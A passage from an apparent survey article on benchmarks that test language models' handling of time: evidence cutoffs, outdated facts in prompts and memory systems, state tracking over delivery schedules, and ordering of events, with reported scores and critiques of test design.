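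The reply is convincing on the basic rule, because the task is to answer only when the evidence is sufficient. But the seven options leave no room for a qualified answer. The most helpful response might be that Renek doubted the criteria and may be the author in question, but no article confirms this. In the port story, with a question date of 1 July and evidence only up to 5 June, the right answer was "Reyl, as of 5 June". NeoQA's format would force a model to choose between naming Reyl and deflecting. A test with written answers could credit the qualification, but someone would have to judge the wording.

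The penalty is also harder to defend for uncertain-specificity questions, because some of their stored answers are debatable. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable interpretations.

### Results from newer models

There appear to be no published NeoQA scores for 2026 models. Related tests suggest that many newer models decline to answer more readily, sometimes too readily.

*EarthRecord* (2026) describes a test in which models use satellite images to answer questions about how land has changed. Twelve of the questions lack sufficient evidence, and each model attempted them three times. Ten models declined to answer in at least 30 of these 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash declined in only 5. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also declined in 38.8% of runs on questions that required it to recognise something in an image, usually without looking at one. It declined 25 of these questions all three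 times, yet Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly all three times, so at least those 12 evidently had sufficient evidence. An ADTScore would penalise both this kind of caution and GPT-4 Turbo's readiness to answer. Twelve questions are too few, and satellite images too different from news, to predict how these models would handle a missing link in a news story.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel that uses real news and moves the evidence cutoff. NeoQA removes articles about one fact but keeps the others, including later ones, so it doesn't reproduce an earlier cutoff. *LiveFact* collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a model write 4,392 claims about them. The tested models judged each claim using evidence up to three days before the headline, up to the day itself, and up to three days after. Human reviewers decided whether the evidence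 at each cutoff was enough to call the claim real or fake. If it was not, the correct label was "ambiguous", which applied to 3,698 claims at the earliest cutoff and 1,489 at the latest.

A program that always answered "ambiguous" at the earliest cutoff would have been right 84% of the time, and none of the 18 models matched it. Qwen3-32B came closest with 82.8%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 80.7%. Llama 3.3 70B reached only 23.7% because it kept giving definite verdicts. As with NeoQA, a model can score well on plain accuracy by always deflecting. Xu and colleagues also report macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, and constant deflection would score about 30 on it. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 64.2, and rose to 79.6 by three days after the headline. It was therefore better than the constant answer at identifying the few claims that the early evidence settled, and it gave definite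 verdicts when more evidence arrived.

A tester who invents the articles can rule out information from after the cutoff, which is harder to do with real news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search result dated January 2024 that contains news of the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search engines also seem to rank old articles partly by what later became important, so even correctly dated results can hint at later events. *LiveFact*'s evidence comes from searches with date limits, so it may include some later information.

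### When later articles stay in the prompt

In NeoQA, the question date determines which articles the model receives. The prompt contains no later articles, so a model could ignore the date and still get every item right. The test therefore shows whether a model notices the limits of its evidence, but not whether it can disregard later articles in its prompt. An auditor who gives a model a company's files for the whole year and asks what the directors knew in June needs it to disregard the later files.

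A tester could use the port story to ask "Who runs the port?" with a question date of 1 July, first giving the model the record up to that date and then the record up to 30 September. The right answer is Tarn both times. If the model changes its answer to Reyl when given the longer record, the later entries caused the error.

A harder version asks who a newspaper reader would have named on 11 June, two days before the paper reported Reyl's suspension. The correct answer is "Reyl", but the prompt includes the later article, so the model has to ignore a true statement about 11 June that nobody had published by that date.

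A tester could do the same with NeoQA's articles, for instance by taking a question that combines the third and ninth events of a timeline, dating it just after the fifth, and supplying the articles about all ten events. The model should deflect even though the prompt contains the answer. Asking the same question without the later articles would show whether the model could deflect at all, and the difference between the two scores would measure the effect of those articles.

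No published benchmark appears to do exactly this with invented news, but similar work exists on real facts. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) used two dated versions of each of 595 Wikipedia pages. One question concerned the ice hockey player Jordan Harris, whose page listed his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and the Boston Bruins in July 2025. For a question date of 1 September 2024, the right answer is the Blue Jackets. Five downloadable models answered such questions with both versions in the prompt, and again after a program had removed the later one.

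| Model | Both versions | Later version removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 68.6% |
| Phi-4 | 33.6% | 56.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 55.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51.5% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.9% | 68.9% |

Removing the later version raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points, even though each version was labeled with its revision date. The absolute scores are low partly because Oh and colleagues accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed form. That rule applied to both columns, so it probably does not explain most of the difference.

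The experiment used a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B, with its reasoning mode switched off. Oh and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but only on questions dated after both versions of a record. At high effort, both models correctly answered every such question about 128 invented records. This shows that they can pass over an older value, but they were not tested on ignoring a newer one.

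Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, found a smaller effect with questions about past years, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. Three older models were 3 to 10 points less accurate when the prompt contained the latest version of a Wikipedia page instead of the one closest to the year in question. This comparison is less controlled because the two versions differ in length and content, and an editor may have deleted the older fact from the latest one.

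*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that would suit the port test. It pairs two conflicting documents with a question about a year before, between or after the dates they mention. When the year falls between those dates, the earlier document is the relevant one, but the later one is still in the prompt.

The instructions also need care, because stating a date does not ensure that a model will apply it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave four models from 2024 an old document that had once been correct, such as a medical recommendation that officials later withdrew. They asked each of 50 questions twice, once with a date when the document was still valid and once with a date when it no longer was. Changing only the date had little effect on the answers. The larger models did much better when the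 prompt also said when the old advice had stopped applying. Qwen2.5-72B then switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 when the prompt gave this information in a sentence and in all 50 when it used a small table.

Where the date appears can matter too. In *ViAdminShift* (2026), which covers the 2025 reorganisation of Vietnam's provinces and wards, models often gave only the old place names when the hidden instructions stated a date after the reform. Putting an "as of" date in the question itself cut the share of such answers by 74 percentage points for GPT-6 with reasoning switched off. A tester could also tell the model to read words such as "currently" as referring to a stated year, as in the prompt from *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026).

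Other dates in the prompt can also cause errors. Oh and colleagues labeled each page version with a collection date, the day someone had downloaded it. For questions about the later date, the newer version's collection date matched the question date, and the older version's was one day later. Swapping these two labels lowered the five models' accuracy by 38 to 51 points, even though the text and revision dates were unchanged. Telling the models not to choose by collection date did not solve the problem. The same swap changed the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by less than 3 points. To be safe, a tester should label each invented article with a publication date and no other date.

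Removing later material before the model reads the prompt is the surest way to keep it out of an answer. This works well for questions about what people knew on a given date, but it can do harm for questions about what was true on that date, because the later documents may include corrections, as Oh and colleagues point out. If the port's newspaper reported on 15 June that Tarn had in fact taken over on the 11th, a model that received only the articles up to 11 June would have no way to find out.

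## Finding the value that held at a given moment

State tracking means applying every change up to a chosen moment and reporting the result. Finding out who ran the port on 1 July requires applying only three changes, which a reader can do easily. NeoQA hardly tests this ability, since most of its questions combine just two sentences. A harder test needs a long series of changes in which missing any one can make the answer wrong.

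Delivery plans are a convenient source of such series. *UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard planning-competition puzzle in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. A planning program finds a sequence of loadings, drives, flights and unloadings that gets every package to its destination. The benchmark uses ten such plans, each with 25 to 33 events, and gives every event a random duration. Templates turn the events into sentences, and a program that follows each package supplies the answers. Places are identified only by codes, so a model cannot answer from memory, as GPT-4 often could with older benchmarks.

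### Where is the package at 9:47 PM?

In one example, loading package p2 into truck t1 lasts from 9:15 to 9:46 PM. Loading package p1 into the same truck starts at 9:49 PM and takes 32 minutes. The truck then drives to another location from 10:34 to 11:13 PM.

A static question names a clock time, as in "Where is p2 at 9:47 PM?" At that time, p2 is in the truck and the truck has not left, so both the truck and the truck's location count as correct. A relative question gives the time indirectly, such as two hours before 12:36 AM. That is 10:36 PM, when p1 is on the road, so the only correct answer is the truck.

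A hypothetical question changes the schedule. For example, if the loading of p1 runs 42 minutes late, where is p2 at 11:41 PM? Every later event happens 42 minutes later, so the truck leaves at 11:16 and arrives at 11:55. At 11:41, p2 is still on the road, although in the original schedule the truck arrived at 11:13.

The same questions come at four levels of difficulty, depending on how the text gives the times.

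| Level | Times in the text | What the reader must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Start and end of each event | Which event covers the moment in question |
| Medium | Start and duration | When each event ends |
| Hard, serial | Duration only, one event after another | Every start and end, by adding up the durations |
| Hard, parallel | Duration only, with some events overlapping | Every start and end, and which events overlap |

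At the two hard levels, the question gives only one clock time, usually the start of the first loading, and the reader has to work out the other times from it.

### When two loadings overlap

Suppose two crews start loading a truck at 2:00 PM. One loads a crate, which takes 20 minutes, and the other loads a piano, which takes 45. The drive to a concert hall takes 30 minutes, and unloading the crate takes 10. The truck cannot leave until both items are aboard, so it leaves at 2:45 and arrives at 3:15. The crate is unloaded by 3:25, so at 3:30 it is in the hall.

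A reader who assumes the loadings happen one after the other adds 20 and 45 minutes, concludes that the truck leaves at 3:05, and wrongly places the crate on the road at 3:30. The loadings happen at the same time, so the departure time depends only on the longer one.

Overlap also changes the effect of a delay. If the crate takes 15 minutes longer, the truck still leaves at 2:45, because the piano crew is still working. If the piano takes 15 minutes longer, everything after it happens 15 minutes later. In a serial plan, either delay would hold up the truck.

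### Scores on the delivery plans

Uddin and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 2,700 questions per level, telling each model to reason step by step. The table shows the average accuracy over the three kinds of question. Three people also answered 15 questions per level.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard, serial | Hard, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 92.9% | 49.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 89.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
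| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.6% | 51.9% | 22.9% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66.9% | 63.7% | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.4% | 61.0% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 84.4% |

Replacing end times with durations made little difference, since finding an event's end time takes one addition. Removing the start times as well cut GPT-4o's accuracy almost in half. The model then has to add up the durations of all the events since the beginning, and omitting one shifts every later time. GPT-4o's accuracy on serial plans fell steadily as the number of events to count rose from 6 to 20. Putting two solved examples in the prompt raised its scores at the hard levels by only three to four points.

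Accuracy depended less on the kind of question than on the level. On serial plans, GPT-4o correctly answered 57.1% of static questions, 47.4% of relative ones and 44.8% of hypothetical ones. On parallel plans, all five models did better on hypothetical questions than on relative ones. One possible reason is that some delays in a parallel plan change nothing, so a model that ignores them is still right.

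Uddin and colleagues read GPT-4o's reasoning for a random sample of 60 errors from the hard levels and recorded the first mistake in each. On serial plans, 60% of the errors came from leaving out an event. Another 25% came from incomplete reasoning, mostly on relative questions, where the model moved on to the final time before working through all the events. In the remaining 15%, it invented an event or object. On parallel plans, 70% of the errors came from treating simultaneous events as consecutive, as in the example of the crate and the piano. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model usually interpreted individual sentences correctly but failed to keep a complete and correct schedule.

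The parallel scores are less certain than the others, because two of the three printed examples for that level have answers that do not match the durations they state. In one, the package starts its journey at 10:09 PM. Loading it into the truck, driving to the airport and unloading it take 176 minutes, and loading it onto the plane takes another 73, so at 1:18 AM it is still being loaded at the first airport. The printed answer lists both the plane, which is acceptable, and the destination airport, which is wrong. If the full answer key contains similar mistakes, some correct answers at this level may have counted as wrong.

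Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on these plans. In a related task from the 2026 paper *Can Large Language Models Reason about Event-Time Stream-Processing Semantics?*, models sort events into time windows by when they happened, which may differ from when a system received them. GPT-4o got 48% of these problems exactly right with step-by-step reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 85%. Sonnet's score fell from 99% on the easiest problems to 74% on the hardest. Newer models would therefore probably do much better on the delivery plans too, but they might still make errors on long ones.

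### Facts replaced during a conversation

Every sentence in a delivery plan reports an event, whereas a change in a conversation may be a passing remark among hundreds that change nothing. Assistants that work with someone for months often rely on a memory system, software that stores notes from past conversations and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateMemBench, which tests whether such systems keep up with changes.

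In one of its scenarios, a user sets a rule for a quarterly bonus. Anything under $1,900 stays in the checking account, anything over $6,200 goes into a retirement account, and amounts in between have two other uses. When a bonus of $7,017 arrives, the user talks at some length about putting it into the retirement account. Later the user mentions that the new bonus is $1,517, and eventually asks whether it will go into the retirement account "like last time". The correct answer is checking, but the wording of the question encourages the superseded value, "the retirement account".

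In another scenario, a user orders 10 snack packs a week and works out that two weeks need 20. The weekly order later drops to 7. Two weeks now need 14 packs, but nobody has stated the new total. The model has to infer that the old total depended on a number that has changed.

A program creates each scenario as a list of changes and replays the list to find the right answer. It also runs several deliberately flawed methods on the same list. One takes the latest mention, another takes the value mentioned most often, and another repeats a stated total without recalculating it. If any of these methods gives a different answer from the full replay, the scenario contains a trap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes the conversation. The benchmark has 234 scenarios with 322 questions; 190 scenarios have about 165 turns and one question each, and 44 have about 600 turns and three questions each.

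### Why the type of error matters

For each question, Fan and colleagues record whether the answer gives the current value, the value the trap was designed to produce, or something else. The trap value is usually an outdated one, though in some scenarios it is the option that people mentioned most. The table shows results for four methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, with its reasoning mode off.

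| Method | Current value | Superseded or trap value | Other error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 48 | 206 | 68 | 14.9% |
| Retrieval by similarity of meaning | 66 | 177 | 79 | 20.5% |
| LightMem, an existing memory system | 4 | 48 | 270 | 1.2% |
| StateMem, the researchers' method | 117 | 158 | 47 | 36.3% |

The first and third methods both did badly but need different repairs, which accuracy alone would not show. With the whole conversation in the prompt, three quarters of the model's errors were trap values. The model had the necessary information but failed to apply the changes, so better retrieval would not have helped. LightMem rarely gave a trap value because it rarely gave any plausible answer. Fan and colleagues suspect that they may not have connected it properly, and do not treat its score as evidence of what it can do.

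DeepSeek gave 48 fewer trap values with StateMem than with the whole conversation. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, StateMem raised the number of correct answers from 48 to 75 but barely reduced the number of trap values, from 211 to 207. Most of that gain came from the model giving fewer unusable answers.

StateMem turns each message into short notes and marks a note as superseded when a later message replaces it. It also records which notes depend on others, so a change in a weekly order, for example, flags the two-week total for recalculation. With DeepSeek, writing notes alone gave 17.4% accuracy. Marking superseded notes raised this to 29.8%, and the complete method reached 36.3%.

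A simpler approach worked even better when the conversation fitted in the prompt. Fan and colleagues told the model to list every change relevant to the question, in order and with turn numbers, before answering. They tried this on 60 of the questions with Mem0, another memory system. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 28.3% with Mem0 alone to 71.7%. Asking for an ordinary summary of the same length raised it to only 56.7%, so having more text does not fully explain the gain from listing changes.

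These percentages do not show how often assistants make such errors in ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues kept a trap scenario only if a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed it in at least three of five attempts. They also designed StateMem to avoid the same kinds of trap. On LongMemEval, an older memory test built by others, DeepSeek scored 65.6% with StateMem and 66.6% with the whole conversation. The models tested were small or medium-sized. Stronger ones may rarely make these mistakes when records are short and clearly dated, as Oh and colleagues found with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

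This grading would be less clear if the test altered real facts. In an example from *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a memory first lists Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later lists Thomas Kyd, so the answer "Beaumarchais" could come from the outdated note or from the model's training. StateMemBench avoids this problem by choosing its values independently of the real data behind its scenarios.

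### Changes that nobody announces

Fan and colleagues state every change outright, but people often leave changes for the listener to infer. Someone who used to live in Seattle may mention setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland without saying they have moved. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios with implied changes like this and hid them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

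In half of the scenarios, the new remark is about the same fact as the old one, as with the two cities. In the other half, it is about something else that affects the old fact. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, and the model must infer that the injury affects the commute.

Each scenario comes with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle because the user rides it every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week, that mentions neither the old fact nor the new one. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for changes to the same fact and the second is for indirect changes.

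| Model | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among the existing models and memory systems, at 55.2%. It usually recognised a change when asked about it directly, but it also usually accepted a question that assumed nothing had changed. A test with only direct questions would therefore have greatly overestimated how well it used the new information.

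LightMem worked better here than on StateMemBench, and Chao and colleagues used it to find where the process fails. For questions with a false assumption, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The errors began when it stored the new remark. It found the related old note among its top three matches in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in memory as if they were equally valid.

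Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a system that decides, as soon as a new remark arrives, whether each related note still holds, has lapsed, needs replacing or has become uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, it scored 68.0% overall, up from 8.7% without it. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so keeping good notes did not ensure that the model used them.

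Implied changes also make the correct answers more debatable. In one scenario, a user has settled in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday in Arizona. Experts reviewed all the scenarios, and the automatic marking agreed with human judgements 95.8% of the time. That agreement is about how responses were marked, so it doesn't show whether the intended conclusion is the only reasonable one.

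### Keeping earlier versions

A memory system that deletes superseded values avoids returning them, but it can't answer questions about those earlier values. Suppose a user moves from Shanghai to Chengdu and then to Suzhou, and asks where they lived before moving to Chengdu. The answer is Shanghai, but a system that keeps only the latest address no longer has it. *LEDGER* (2026) describes the same weakness in Mem0, where an update overwrites the stored text.

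In *TEM*, Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026) tested the effect of keeping every version of a fact. They wrote 420 questions about the homes, jobs and favourite drinks of 60 invented people, 180 about the present and 240 about the past. They compared three kinds of memory that differed only in how they handled old facts. One overwrote them, another kept all versions in order, and the third, TEM, also kept them in order but labelled every version except the latest "historical". The table shows the results for the 60 questions about where someone lived just before their latest move.

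| Model | Overwritten | Kept in order | Kept in order and labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 41.7% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.3% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 76.7% | 96.7% |

The label raised scores by 17 to 56 points across all 420 questions, although it added no new facts, since a careful reader could tell from the order which versions were old. These small models evidently did not use the order reliably.

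The scoring was lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name anywhere, so a response that listed all three cities would have passed. The label also made almost no difference on LoCoMo, a public set of questions about long conversations, where many questions depend on details of events. The label helps a model choose between versions of a fact but does not supply other details a question may require.

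*StaleBench* (2026) shows that the way a system presents old versions affects the accuracy of the final answers. Two methods returned the same top result for every question, but their final answers differed in accuracy by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. The prompts in these comparisons did not show dates. A system can therefore rank the newest version first without making clear which version the model should use.

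### Does the latest value always win?

The simplest way to handle changes is to treat the latest value as the correct one. This works very well if every change is a real replacement and every question is about the present. Yadav (2026) tested this rule on software facts, such as port numbers and function names, in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, a paper promoting his company's memory product. The old and new statements were identical except for the value, so only their order showed which was current. A small model using ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time. When a program removed the older value each time a new one arrived, the rate fell to between 0% and 3%.

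But the rule fails for questions about an earlier date, as the Shanghai question shows. A test with questions only about the present cannot detect this failure. In STALE, for example, the later evidence is meant to override the earlier evidence in every scenario, so a system never loses points for preferring it.

Corrections are harder because they can look just like changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an example in which an assistant is told on Monday that a project is due on Friday, and on Thursday that the deadline has moved to the following Monday. If someone asks what the deadline was as of Tuesday, the answer is the earlier value, Friday. Suppose the user had instead said on Thursday that Friday was a mistake and the deadline had always been the following Monday. The answer for Tuesday would then be the latest value, the following Monday, even though the assistant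 had Friday on record that day.

The guide recommends that memory systems, like auditable databases, record both when a fact was true and when the system stored it as true. The systems can then distinguish a fact that stopped being true from one that was never true. But many systems have only the time when someone mentioned a fact. Song and colleagues order versions of a fact by the conversation they came from, and acknowledge that this order can be wrong when someone reports an event late. *LEDGER* has the same limitation, since it treats a value as true from the moment someone states it.

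*MoM* (2026) points out that deciding by timestamp also leaves no way to record an unresolved conflict or reopen an earlier decision. If two reports disagree, the later one wins even if it came from a less reliable source. If someone then withdraws the later report, the system needs to restore the earlier value, which it can do only if it has kept it.

After a temporary change expires, the latest statement can be wrong even for a question about the present. If an employee is told to use car park B until 14 June, that may still be the latest statement about parking on 20 June, because nobody needs to announce the return to the usual car park. The broken leg in STALE is similar, since it may only interrupt the cycling for some weeks or months. The conversation gives no end date, so at some point the right answer changes from "no" to "unknown".

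A program can miss a return to an earlier value even when someone announces it. Yadav's system starts by discarding exact repeats of stored statements. If the port number goes from 8000 to 8080 and back to 8000, the third statement is identical to the first. A program that compared it with retired facts as well as current ones would discard it as a duplicate and keep 8080 as the current value.

A system can also make the opposite mistake and update too readily. StateMemBench includes 39 questions in which a later remark should not change the value. With DeepSeek, retrieval by similarity of meaning got all 39 right, but only 8.6% of the 116 questions in which the value had changed. It seems to have passed the 39 by favouring the established value rather than by judging which remarks mattered. StateMem got 87.2% of the first group right and 30.2% of the second.

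A synthetic timeline can include all these cases, because the tester decides what each event changes and for how long. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a synthetic benchmark that covers several of them. Of its 530 questions, 120 concern facts with a fixed end date, 100 concern values that change and then change back, and 80 pair a question about the present with one about the past. It does not list corrections as a separate category. A tester could add them by writing two versions of each Thursday message, one announcing a change and one admitting a mistake, and asking after each what the value was on Tuesday. A model that gives the same answer both times has not distinguished a change from a correction.

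## Putting events in order

To report the latest value of a fact, a model has to work out which event came last. Researchers use "ordering" for this and several other tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. The port story has an example of each task.

| Task | Question about the port | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two dates | Did Tarn take over before Reyl's suspension? | No, two days after it |
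| Find the next or previous one | Who took over from Tarn? | Reyl |
| Find the first or last | Who is the first person in the record to run the port? | Reyl |
| Sort a list | Who ran the port, in order? | Reyl, Tarn, Reyl |
| Relate two periods | Did Tarn's whole spell fall within Reyl's suspension? | Yes |

A model can compare two dates without using the rest of the record, but to find Tarn's successor it has to check every other appointment, since any of them might be the next one after Tarn's. To sort all the events, it has to order every pair correctly, and *n* events form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 events form 45 and 100 form 4,950. The tester also has to say whether each item in a list is a person or an appointment. Someone asked to list the people who ran the port might reasonably answer "Reyl, Tarn", because Reyl's return adds no new person.

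### When events take time

A date can be earlier than, later than or the same as another. Two periods can be related in 13 ways, depending on how their starts and ends compare. The computer scientist James Allen set out these relations in 1983. The table adds a strike, an audit, an inspection and a pay allowance to the port story.

| Relation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | X ends, then Y starts after a gap | Reyl's first spell, Tarn's spell |
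| X meets Y | Y starts at the moment X ends | Reyl's first spell, Reyl's suspension |
| X overlaps Y | X starts first, and Y starts before X ends and outlasts it | Tarn's spell, a strike from 20 August to 10 September |
| X starts Y | They start together and X ends first | An audit from 12 to 30 June, Tarn's spell |
| X during Y | X starts later and ends earlier | An inspection in early July, Tarn's spell |
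| X finishes Y | X starts later and they end together | Tarn's spell, Reyl's suspension |
| X equals Y | They start and end together | Tarn's allowance as acting director, Tarn's spell |

Every relation except "equals" has a converse. For example, if the inspection is during Tarn's spell, then Tarn's spell contains the inspection. The six converses bring the total to 13.

Two relations can imply a third. Reyl's first spell meets the suspension, and the suspension meets Reyl's second spell, so the first spell must be before the second. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested these rules on their own, with 195 questions about periods called x, y and z. GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, got 193, 193 and 192 right in three runs, and only one of its seven errors was about combining two relations. So a strong model from late 2025 could apply the rules almost perfectly when given the relations.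 Replacing the relations' names with nonsense words made little difference to an older model, o1, so memorised tables are probably not the whole explanation.

### A network of invented facts

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) includes a synthetic test that covers most of the other ordering tasks, and a separate part on date arithmetic. For the ordering test, which the paper calls semantic, a program generates a random graph of 5 to 30 linked entities. It gives the entities neutral names such as E11 and labels each link with one to three relations, such as R17. It then assigns each relation a time interval and writes it as a sentence, for example "E11 was the R21 of E23 from 1983 to 1985." Finally, it searches these facts for a question that has a definite answer.

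In one example, the model reads 13 facts and must name the entity that was the R90 of E69 immediately after E92. E92 was the R90 of E69 from 1993 to 1996, and E59 was the R90 of E69 from 1999 to 2000, so the answer is E59. A model that ignores the direction of the relation may answer E42 instead, because E69 was the R90 of E42 from 1997 to 2001, which starts sooner after 1996.

There are ten questions for each combination of seven kinds of graph and eight types of question, or 560 in all. Each question appears with its facts in five arrangements, which makes 2,800 items. Fatemi and colleagues tested five models in the summer of 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

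| Question | Average of five models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| When did E69 start being the R90 of E22? | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| How long was E24 the R53 of E11 the second time? | 74.3% | 88.9% |
| Who was the first R35 of E91? | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Whose R82 was E94 when E83 became the R20 of E59? | 64.3% | 75.7% |
| Who was the R17 of E69 in 1932? | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| Who was the R20 of E6 immediately before E59? | 56.4% | 64.0% |
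| How many entities were the R82 of E27 between 1952 and 1957? | 54.2% | 63.7% |
| Sort the entities that were the R17 of E69 | 31.7% | 38.6% |

The models did much better at saying when a relation started than at saying who held it in a given year, although a single fact is enough to answer either question. To say when E69 became the R90 of E22, a model can find the sentence that contains both names and copy a year from it. To name the R17 of E69 in 1932, it has to check the interval for each R17 of E69 to see whether it includes 1932.

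The wording of a before-or-after question can also affect a model's answer. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Temporal Referential Consistency*, asked models who employed Jaroslav Pelikan right before January 1949 and who employed him right before Concordia Seminary, which he joined that month. The answer to both is Valparaiso University. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three solved examples in its prompt, correctly answered 36.4% of questions that named an event and 25.4% of those that gave a date. When the examples included written-out reasoning, the scores rose to 40.2% and 36.4% and the gap narrowed, but the model gave the same answer to both versions only 42.2% of the time. It had to answer from memory, and an employer's name may be a better reminder than a date, so the gap might be smaller if the prompt included the facts.

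Models released in 2026 appear to have no published *Test of Time* scores. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) includes a rerun on older or smaller models, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 66.9% and GPT-5 nano scored 32.0%. The paper gives one figure per model and counts badly formatted answers as wrong, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

Future high scores will also need careful interpretation if developers have trained models on similar questions. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models separately on each of the two parts of *Test of Time* and each of two comparable parts of another benchmark, TRAM. The models improved by 7 to 23 points on the part they had trained on, but changed by only −3 to +1 points on the matching part of the other benchmark. They had evidently learned to handle a particular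 kind of question rather than to reason better about order in general. Abbood and colleagues also note that questions about how long a relation lasted and how many entities held it require arithmetic, so even the semantic part does not test order alone.

### Missing and misplaced items

A sorted list can have the wrong members or have the right members in the wrong order. Fatemi and colleagues measured membership with precision, the share of listed entities that belong on the list, and recall, the share of correct entities that the model listed.

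| Model | Precision | Recall | Lists exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 74% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 83% | 36.3% |
| Mistral Large | 62% | 65% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 56% | 28.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73% | 75% | 24.0% |

Many lists failed because they didn't contain the right entities. GPT-4 Turbo gave too few about half the time, and in the most crowded graphs it found only 23% of those it needed. Claude 3 Sonnet was much better at finding the right entities but produced fewer perfect lists, which suggests that it more often put them in the wrong order. Fatemi and colleagues conclude the same about Gemini 1.5 Pro compared with GPT-4o. This is plausible but not certain, because a model's average score for finding entities doesn't show how many of its lists had exactly the right ones. A tester could check by scoring the order only on lists with the right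 entities.

### How the facts are arranged

In *Test of Time*, the order of the facts in the prompt had a large effect on models' answers, even though every fact carries a date and the order should therefore not matter.

| Arrangement | Average of five models | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 58.8% | 45.7% | 60.7% | 68.9% |
| By start time, then relation | 59.6% | 47.7% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
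| By start time, then target entity | 61.4% | 49.1% | 61.6% | 70.0% |
| By relation, then start time | 64.9% | 54.3% | 65.4% | 72.1% |
| By target entity, then start time | 72.0% | 73.6% | 62.6% | 81.1% |

The target entity is the one after "of", such as E69 in "the R17 of E69". Most of the questions ask about such an entity, so grouping the facts by target puts the possible answers together in date order. This leaves the model much less searching and sorting to do. Putting all the facts in chronological order helped very little, probably because the relevant facts were still scattered among the others.

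The arrangement also changed the ranking of the models. Claude 3 Sonnet came last when the facts were shuffled, 15 points behind GPT-4 Turbo, but was 11 points ahead of it when they were grouped by target. A benchmark that uses only one arrangement could therefore rank two models in the wrong order for someone whose records are arranged differently. Testers should use several arrangements and report a score for each, or at least state which one they used.

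### Is it the shape of the network or its size?

Accuracy varied even more between kinds of graph. Fatemi and colleagues later generated about 50,000 questions and ran them on Gemini 1.5 Pro alone. The table includes those results and the average number of facts per graph in the original set.

| Kind of graph | Facts | Average of five models | Gemini 1.5 Pro, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from Wikidata, with names replaced | 25 | 86.2% | 88.7% |
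| Star (everything linked to one entity) | 34 | 74.7% | 73.8% |
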